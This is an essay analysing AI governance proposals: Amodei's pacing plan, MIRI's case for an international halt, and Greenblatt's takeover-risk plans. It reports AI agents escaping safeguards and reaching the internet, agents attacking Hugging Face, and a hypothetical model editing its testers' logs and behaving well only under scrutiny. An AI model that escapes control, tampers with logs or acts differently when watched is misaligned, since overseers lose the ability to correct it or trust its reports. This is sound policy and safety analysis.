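| Embedded evaluators | Outside safety assessors work inside each company with access like that of employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models | Each company. Anthropic committed itself immediately and wants governments to make the others follow |
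| Democratic coordination | Frontier developers agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate as far as they can, and work out how to verify that everyone complies | The United States and other democratic governments |

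The evaluators come first because the rest depends on them. A company that agrees to slow down could break its promise months before releasing anything, by training a new model or using it internally, and its rivals would have no way to know. Evaluators who can watch the training could alert them.

Companies need government help with the next step because some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. The restrictions may make China less willing to cooperate, but they protect the American lead, which gives American companies more room to slow down. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a Toda Peace Institute essay responding to an earlier proposal by Amodei, argues that if the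 risks are as large as he thinks, a coalition of democracies can't manage them alone. It recommends that a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

### How the other companies responded

Within nine hours of the publication of Amodei's essay, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI supplies Anthropic with data centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, according to the technology commentator Parekh in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, did not agree. Most AI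 companies depend on Nvidia's chips.

Endorsements are easy to give, so what the companies did next matters more. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' abilities, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Nobody had yet agreed on any limit, so DeepMind broke no promise, but its endorsement had evidently not stopped it from using the method that worries Amodei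 most.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026) turned his plan into an outline for American legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also from November 30. In it, he objects to describing AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers and governments can make the risks "very small" by making the right choices.

He also considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are too great to give up, and that he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever lost this belief. His point about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a halt by democracies alone, but a much weaker one to a halt that China also joined and that each side could verify.

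The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would have five main elements:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block training and internal use as well as public release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
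- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Parekh thinks no head of a frontier company had proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement before Amodei. Amodei doesn't want to ban AI from AI research, because companies have used it for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. But he thinks AI may soon be capable of "full" recursive self-improvement, without any human involvement, and considers it dangerous for any company to try.

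To keep companies away from that extreme, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, the company couldn't use the new model to make future frontier models more capable, though the proposal wouldn't stop its researchers from continuing to work with older models. This would give people some time to examine each model before it could influence the next one.

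For the fifth element, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he is open to that but prefers capability thresholds, because a company could then go faster by making its models safer. He suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is necessary.

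Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but he thinks limits on computing power are more promising. He expects unavoidable arguments over when to block a model, because the science of risk assessment is immature. A limit on computing power would avoid many of these arguments, since an inspector wouldn't have to decide whether a model was safe. But it would slow a company with excellent safety methods as much as one with none. The choice between the two methods depends mostly on how much anyone can trust current alignment tests.

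### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic has adopted a weaker form of the speed limit without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) treats the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

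Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of data. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company wants better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. He calls the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

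Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and restricted its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It moved dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior technical leaders. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have access similar to its employees'.

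Constantin notes that these steps came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Anthropic's safety policy requires a delay at that point only if the company has a significant lead, and Amodei's remark about companies being a few months apart suggests it will rarely have one. So Anthropic has probably done somewhat more than its policy required. This also shows that a company can slow down a little on its own, at least while it's doing well. The signatories' claim about competitive pressure is more convincing for delays longer than a company's lead.

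### Who benefits from a slowdown

Some critics think the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect their position. Berkowitz reported that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) and to concentrate power in Anthropic.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, makes a more careful version of this argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the company's stock market listing. Karpf also observes that Anthropic already does the testing and auditing Amodei wants the government to require. He expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way,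 and he doesn't think an industry should design its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well.

Karpf is especially sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn that much from the industry's own funders aren't independent, and those who earn a fifth of it to do similar work beside Anthropic's staff will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

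Amodei's second essay, published after Karpf's criticism, answers part of it. Under his proposal, evaluators would be compulsory, and the government could block a model regardless of its developer's view. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages and strongly agrees with them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that only wanted to protect its position would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

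The worry about evaluators' independence is harder to answer. When METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, Anthropic kept the most useful evidence out of the published version. An evaluator working inside the company may see everything and still be unable to tell the public much about it. A law could fix this by giving evaluators the right to report to a regulator and requiring that they be paid from a common fund, but Amodei's commitment can't, because it covers only Anthropic.

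Investors didn't seem to treat the delay as a sacrifice, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. It's hard to know why they rose. One day's trading is weak evidence, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. But if markets reward visible caution, companies have more room to be cautious than they usually claim.

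### Whether it would slow AI enough

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the first essay, he complained that Amodei only wanted to slow to about 50 when the driver needed to stop. After the 14-day wait was announced, he thought the speed was closer to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models separate Anthropic from one it can't control, and that no progress happens during the waits. The policy would then gain 84 days (6 × 14). He regards these assumptions as optimistic. He also objects to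 making the longer wait conditional on what competitors do, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it.

Lifland tried to model the delays. His median estimate is that if every company waited 60 to 90 days after each improvement, starting in January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

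The figures are very uncertain, but they are so small because research continues during the wait, with older models and human staff. A company loses only the extra help that the newest model would have given, and it can keep improving its methods while pretraining is on hold. By this reasoning, the waits don't add up as Häggström assumes, and Anthropic's 14 days would gain even less than he allows.

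Mowshowitz questions the proposal's premise. He thinks Amodei must believe that excellent management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since otherwise Anthropic's strategy of leading by example wouldn't make sense. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness makes things worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he complains that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it. If he is right, the case for pacing, much like the case for ordinary care, relies on the hope that alignment will turn out to be manageable with a bit more time.

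### The three-month lead under a common speed limit

Under Amodei's proposed law, the hypothetical company would have had to assess the risks before its researchers began using the new model every day. Embedded evaluators would have seen the six log edits too. If the company then asked for a slowdown, its rivals could hear about the evidence from the evaluators rather than from a competitor with a product to protect.

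The company needed four weeks to find the cause of the edits, five to retrain the model and four to test it again, or 91 days in all. Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would cover half of that search. A 60-day wait would end three days before the retraining did, while a 90-day wait would cover everything except the last day of testing. The company would also keep its lead, because a rival three months behind would finish a comparable model at about the time the company's wait ended, and would then have to begin its own wait. Lawmakers would need to decide whether a retrained model counts as a new one, because if it does, the company's wait would start again.

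A waiting period doesn't oblige the company to solve the problem, though. It could spend the 90 days on something else and deploy the model on day 91 with the edits still unexplained. Someone would then have to decide whether to block it, and Amodei's principles support different answers. Six ambiguous edits probably won't be enough to block the model if the government has to show that it poses an unacceptable risk, but they could be if the company has to show that its safety measures have kept up with the model's abilities. Lawmakers would have to choose who carries the burden of proof, and for a model that may behave well only when it expects scrutiny, that choice could matter more than the length of the wait.

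A Chinese developer wouldn't have to observe the 60-to-90-day wait. If it was 6 to 12 months behind, the American companies would probably still be ahead after the delays that Lifland estimates the wait would cause. They wouldn't stay ahead through the many years of slowdown that he thinks safety requires, so he wants China to be part of the agreement.

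## The case for an international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the development of more capable AI everywhere until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. This proposal goes further than a long slowdown that includes China. MIRI did technical alignment research for most of its history and began to concentrate on policy in 2023. Its best-known argument for a halt is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

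Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, writes that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will most likely die. Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

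### The argument in four steps

1. Present methods don't give developers reliable control over what an AI system wants.
2. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on systems too strong to correct.
3. One failure, anywhere in the world, is enough to kill everyone.
4. So no developer can make the world safe by being careful, and everyone has to stop.

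Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in a thin sense. A chess program wants to win in that it defends its pieces and lays traps, whatever is going on inside it. Training for success produces systems that pursue goals in this sense, but nobody writes the goals in. Kraus (2025), reviewing their book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains their comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who survived and reproduced, but it produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. Training a model to be helpful and honest could likewise leave it with some strange aim that went along with helpfulness during training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's proposal for a halt, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues add that developers still can't prevent jailbreaks or stop models from cheating on tasks,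 and describe these problems as far easier than aligning a superintelligence.

The case for a halt depends mostly on the claim about testing. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone if it preferred to, and the time after. All safe testing happens in the first period. Suppose you let your colleague Bob play dictator of a small town before making him dictator of your country. If he behaves well, you have learned very little about how he would behave with an army, because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job.

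Developers could try to fool a weak AI into thinking it could take over, and train it not to try. But an AI that falls for fake weapons differs from one that can build real weapons and understands them in detail. Researchers could also try to read a system's internal states and predict how it would respond to a real opportunity to take over. That prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become more capable, and the theory would not be fully tested until the real opportunity came. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about plans for several superintelligences to police one another, since humanity would get only one try.

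Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes that nobody could fully test in the conditions they would meet. But this takes a solid understanding of the machine, which they think AI researchers lack. Even many successful predictions may not be enough. They imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for an interstellar delivery at close to the speed of light, and destruction if it fails. Newtonian mechanics had an excellent record, but it breaks down at such speeds, and one of the few hints of this was a slight anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who forbade the launch because of that anomaly would have been right, even though the scientists would have thought the decision very unfair.

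One failure is enough because a superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use technology that nobody else has thought of. Even if it didn't hate anyone, humans could die as a side effect of whatever it was doing, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

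If that's right, a careful company that stops only ensures that it won't be the one to cause the catastrophe. MIRI (2025) thinks that even if governments banned every AI project except one under tight international control, by far the most likely result would still be that everyone dies. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, which TIME published in March 2023, Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

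In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the book's case to try out a method for assessing whether decision makers understand a safety argument. They point out that even if every claim about superintelligence is true, the case for a treaty depends on two more claims: that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe, and that governments need it now. They judge that the book argues for these "far less fully".

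### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher (2025), governance researchers at MIRI itself, do some of the missing work in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They compare a halt with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate each for four dangers. One of these is "lock-in", where the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

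| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light-touch | Private companies keep developing AI with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US national project | The American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Great powers keep each other's AI projects slow by threatening to disrupt them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
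| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

The light-touch scenario is closest to the present. For it to end well, companies would have to align their systems while racing each other and protect model weights from foreign governments, and defences would have to keep up with new weapons. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about all of this. They also doubt that governments would leave such powerful technology in private hands for long, so they expect the scenario to turn into something else.

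The national project requires more things to go right. The United States would have to stay ahead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war with the countries it was overtaking, overcome any hardware or software limits, align the resulting AI, turn its lead into decisive power, and then prevent anyone at home from seizing that power. If each of these seven steps had an independent 80% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of all seven succeeding would be about 21%.

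Threats of sabotage work only if each side can see what the other is building and can disrupt it before it brings a decisive advantage. That requires security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let foreign intelligence agencies in. Large data centres are easy to find and attack, but if dangerous AI came to need far fewer chips, the threats would no longer be effective. A country might also carry out its threats, which is why Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

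Barnett and Scher's preferred scenario relies on an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI worldwide. Governments could build it before they agreed that a halt was necessary, and it would also help against terrorism. They might use it to deal with an emergency, such as an escaped AI system, and then to pause AI development for months or years while they prepared a moratorium that could last decades. For this to end well, governments would have to act in time, catch violations, and maintain the halt until researchers had solved alignment. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt is difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy".

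They judge only a halt acceptable because in the other scenarios somebody may well build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. But the risk ratings are their own judgements, based mainly on general descriptions of the scenarios, and the low ratings for a halt seem to assume that it works. If honest countries stopped while a secret project continued, the risk of losing control might be no lower than it is now, and the risk of war could be higher.

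### Learning from weaker systems

Present models supply evidence about alignment, some of it encouraging. Leike's colleagues at Anthropic nearly eliminated some alarming behaviour in their tests by making simple changes to training. Kraus adds that the comparison with evolution is misleading, because nobody supervised evolution, while AI developers can stop training, check how it is going, introduce clever tests and change course.

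Yudkowsky and Soares would compare such results to the successes of Newtonian mechanics. The results are real, but they come from systems that had no realistic way to take over. This is a good reason not to treat them as proof of safety. But many theories keep working outside the range in which people first tested them, so it isn't evidence that alignment methods will fail.

Kraus also objects that there may be no clean break between AI that people can safely study and AI that could kill everyone. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, developers can use one to make the next safer and watch for methods that start to fail. Kraus finds that the book doesn't make clear why there would be a break. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, another critical review, also complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

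MIRI has a reason to expect rapid change. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) points out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. A comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects stronger rivals later, and that its failure would warn people. But the comment adds that a later AI that is 95% sure of winning would still be in a situation that no AI has been observed in before.

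The events of 2026 partly support both sides. AI agents broke loose while they were weak enough for people to stop them, as Kraus's view would predict. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) observes that agents began to get loose inside OpenAI in May, that the company said little about it until the end of July, and that outsiders learned only in August how bad it had been. Gradual progress helps only if people learn from each failure before the next generation of AI arrives. That gets harder if AI keeps shortening the time between generations, even without a sudden jump in capability.

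The argument about testing also creates a problem for MIRI. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had a record of solving such problems over several years and agreed on methods for superintelligence. But that record would come from systems too weak to take over, as today's evidence does. A thirty-year halt couldn't make the decisive test easier to rehearse. It could only give researchers time to develop a theory good enough to get the test right the first time, without building stronger systems to learn from. Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous AI. If he was right, 2023 would have been a bad time to halt, and the case for halting now depends partly on how much researchers can learn from today's models.

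### Using AI to align AI

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that AI could speed up alignment research, and Leike shares this hope. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable systems would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to believe either that the AIs doing the research were aligned, or that misaligned ones could be made to do useful work. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble.

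This reply is strong against someone who is sure the plan will work, but weaker against Kraus, who says only that it's hard to rule out AI systems that are capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that humans can't tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. If so, even a trustworthy AI would have trouble convincing people that its solution was right. Kraus finds the claim rather bold.

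Kraus also objects to the book's fictional account of how superintelligence arrives, in which an AI called Sable takes over the world and nobody does serious safety testing or regulates AI. In September 2026, the heads of the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, which gives some support to Kraus's point that society won't move toward superintelligence oblivious to the risks.

### Whether one failure is enough

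A misaligned superintelligence might lose a conflict with humanity. Kraus points out that Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, has to get past many obstacles, and people could make each one harder. AI companies could protect their model weights, biology laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a powerful system writes. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AI agents, many of which could help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side either, and that the agents might cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

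This disagreement depends mostly on the one about alignment. If developers can make most AI systems fairly reliable, one careless company needn't doom everyone, and the world could tolerate a few violations of whatever rules it had. If they can't, adding more AI systems doesn't help. Neither Kraus's list of obstacles nor the authors' story shows how a real conflict would go, but a substantial chance that the AI would win is enough to make MIRI's case worth taking seriously.

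### What a halt would cost

The obvious drawback of a halt is losing the benefits of better AI. Barrett and colleagues list economic, military, political, scientific and medical losses for a nation that halts by mistake, and add that it could fall behind countries that don't halt. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's AI and allow new systems for narrow purposes such as self-driving cars. But medical research might still lose a great deal without more capable general AI, and people who died during the halt wouldn't benefit when it ended.

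*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most proposals therefore plan for an end to the restrictions. Supporters mainly reply that a government can leave an unnecessary treaty, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This argument is strong when the losses from a halt are small or temporary, but weaker when the halt lasts several decades. How much to give up also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

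A halt would restrict research as well as large training runs. According to a study that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 59,000 chips today would need only one chip ten years from now. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers or let the halt fail. To avoid this, MIRI proposes banning research into more efficient methods, though it admits that such a ban would normally be a bad idea.

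Enforcing a halt would require the power to inspect data centres and keep track of researchers, which could be useful to a dictator. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is much more dangerous, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some nuclear research, and they suggest joint control, narrow legal powers and openness as protections against abuse.

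Barnett and Scher are probably right that a halt would concentrate less power than a successful race. But they rate the risk of lock-in as "mid" for both a halt and the present light-touch approach, so their ratings don't support the stronger claim that a halt is much safer. A halt would be safer if the light-touch approach turned into a national project, as they fear it might.

### War and cheating

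Scher and colleagues would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the forbidden project. Such action might be manageable against a small country. But China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and if one struck the other's secret project, it might believe it was preventing human extinction.

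Their plan also leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI, and they acknowledge that a country might then be able to break out of the halt quickly. A quicker breakout would leave less time for diplomacy. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. Barnett and Scher rate a halt's risk of war as low, but they also say more research is needed on how governments should respond to violations and which back channels they would need. Supporters of a halt have answered the objection that it could cause a war less well than any other, though they can fairly reply that a race to superintelligence might cause one too.

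Critics also argue that each state would have an incentive to continue development in secret, even if all states would be better off with a moratorium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) replies that under some conditions a state's own interest favours a moratorium. As an example with invented figures, suppose a state believes that losing control of superintelligence would be 20 times as bad as winning the race would be good, and that its rivals are keeping to the agreement. Cheating would then be worthwhile only if the state put the chance of losing control below 1 in 21, or about 5%.

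This helps only if leaders believe the danger is real. A leader who thinks that AI is an ordinary technology, or that a rival is already cheating, would expect to gain by cheating too. Barnett and Scher call agreement among decision makers the most difficult hurdle. Good inspections could make secret projects much harder to run, but Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to choose between letting a hidden project continue and abandoning the halt to build superintelligence themselves.

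Some people who take the danger seriously would therefore try something less ambitious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that channeling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. It compares plans for international control of AI with the 1940s plans for atomic energy, which ran into some of the same obstacles, and describes joint research on safety as more promising. MIRI would welcome the research but not the continued development of more capable systems.

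### The three-month lead under a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares would care less about the six log edits than the hypothetical company does. If its staff spent 91 days finding the cause, retraining the model and testing it again, they might have a model that passed every test but would still know little about how a much more capable successor would behave once it could overpower humans. Yudkowsky and Soares would want the company to stop trying to build that successor even if the edits turned out to have an innocent explanation.

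But if the hypothetical company stopped alone, its rivals would catch up in three months and continue. If the American government stopped every American company, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up, which would give the hypothetical company time to go through its 91-day process twice. In his 2023 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but far too little. Barnett and Scher argue that the United States would sacrifice enough by pausing to show China that it was serious, and that diplomats could use the months to negotiate a wider halt.

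The log edits might help a little to persuade governments. Barnett and Scher note that people react very differently to the same evidence of danger, and six ambiguous edits in several thousand runs are easy to dismiss. There's also a risk that nobody takes responsibility. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* that policymakers often assume the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry expect regulation to solve the problem. If the company hands over its evidence and goes back to work, it would also be leaving the problem to regulators.

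If governments agreed to a halt, the company could keep selling its older models and take years to study the edits. The new model would be harder to deal with, because MIRI's proposal mainly restricts training, on the assumption that governments will halt training before anyone has produced a system that is dangerous to use. If the new model could already do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, starting with the researchers who use it every day.

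## How estimated risk falls as cooperation buys time

Barnett and Scher rated the dangers of their four scenarios as low, mid or high. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar comparison using percentages in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He describes five levels of political will to deal with misalignment and the lead time developers would have at each. He estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% with almost no effort to prevent it.

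### The five plans

| Plan | Who acts | Lead time for safety work | What they do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI capabilities grow slowly and under control |
| B | The US government, which secures the lead time | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety for that period |
| C | A leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over quickly to AI systems |
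| D | A small team inside a company that otherwise does little | Little or none | Use limited computing power to reduce risk, get useful research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Little or none | Try to create more political will |

In a handover, people put AI systems in charge of work such as safety research, which includes much of the work of making later AI safe. Under Plan C the handover could be "janky", because a company with only a few months to spare might have to trust these systems before it had finished checking them.

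The hypothetical company with a three-month lead is in Plan C if its managers are willing to use the lead to investigate the six log edits. If they insist on releasing the model on schedule and leave a few worried employees to investigate with whatever computing power they can get, it is in Plan D. So a decision by one company's management can make the difference between Plan C and Plan D.

*AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, uses the same letters somewhat differently. Greenblatt is one of its six listed authors, according to *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, explains the newer version in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Plan A is still a long slowdown under an international agreement, but Plan B now includes sabotage of Chinese AI projects, Plan D is an unrestrained race, and a new Plan S would shut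 AI development down.

### What each step is worth

Going all the way from Plan E to Plan A would cut Greenblatt's estimate by 68 percentage points. If the four steps were equal, each would be worth 17 points. But it seems more natural to suppose that each step removes the same share of whatever risk remains. That share would have to be about 45%, and the risk would fall from 75% to roughly 41%, 23%, 13% and finally 7%. (The three middle figures follow from this assumption and aren't Greenblatt's.)

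| Step | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E to D | 75% | 41% | 34 |
| D to C | 41% | 23% | 19 |
| C to B | 23% | 13% | 10 |
| B to A | 13% | 7% | 6 |

On this assumption, the step that needs the least political will reduces the risk the most. Having a few people do safety work inside a reckless company would reduce it about six times as much as turning an American effort into an international one. That last step would still nearly halve the remaining risk, and whether that justifies the trouble depends on how much risk people are prepared to accept.

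The overall risk also depends on how likely each of the five worlds is. If they were equally likely, it would be about 32%. Greenblatt's own estimate is slightly higher. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he and Shlegeris discuss his figure of 35% for misaligned takeover, which rises to 50% if it includes disasters such as a seizure of power by people who go on to do terrible things. Asked in 2026 about takeover by 2040, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he said "around 35 or 40%". By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he was helping to investigate the incident. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, but he doesn't seem to have changed his mind much.

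### Why he recommends working on the worse plans

Greenblatt recommends that most effort go into Plans C and D, even though these estimates might seem to favor work on Plan A. Under Plans C and D, a lot depends on the leaders and staff of AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours that a lot of the risk is in desperate, pessimistic scenarios, and that people in AI safety had paid too much attention to overly optimistic ones.

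A rough calculation shows why this can make sense. *AI 2040* gives something like its Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. If the chance is 10%, and the risk of takeover is 7% with Plan A and 35% overall, then the average risk without Plan A must be about 38%. Doubling the chance of Plan A to 20% would lower the overall risk by about 3 percentage points. Cutting the average risk without Plan A by a tenth, from 38% to 34%, would lower the overall risk by slightly more.

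Doubling the chance of an agreement between the United States and China would be hard for any campaign. Making careless companies a tenth safer may be easier, especially for someone who already works at one. But the comparison is close enough that a person with influence in Washington or Beijing could reasonably pursue the agreement instead, and some work helps in both cases. For example, better ways to catch a model tampering with its testers' log would be useful both to a small team in a hurry and to inspectors with ten years. Greenblatt has since helped write a detailed plan for international agreement.

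### How much the numbers can tell us

These figures are the judgement of one researcher, Greenblatt. He is a good forecaster, and Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* mentions that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a ranking of AI forecasts for 2025. The ranking is evidence that he can predict a year of AI progress, but nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that many of the arguments are complicated, conceptual and hard to settle, and that he may be getting a lot wrong. He also thinks that if AI takes over, it will probably be for some odd reason that he and his host never mentioned.

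Other people's estimates differ considerably. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with Plan A. That is about twice Greenblatt's figure for takeover under the same plan, though the two categories may not match exactly. Karnofsky gives roughly even odds that things go well if the world stays reckless. One reader in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the major companies carry on roughly as they have.

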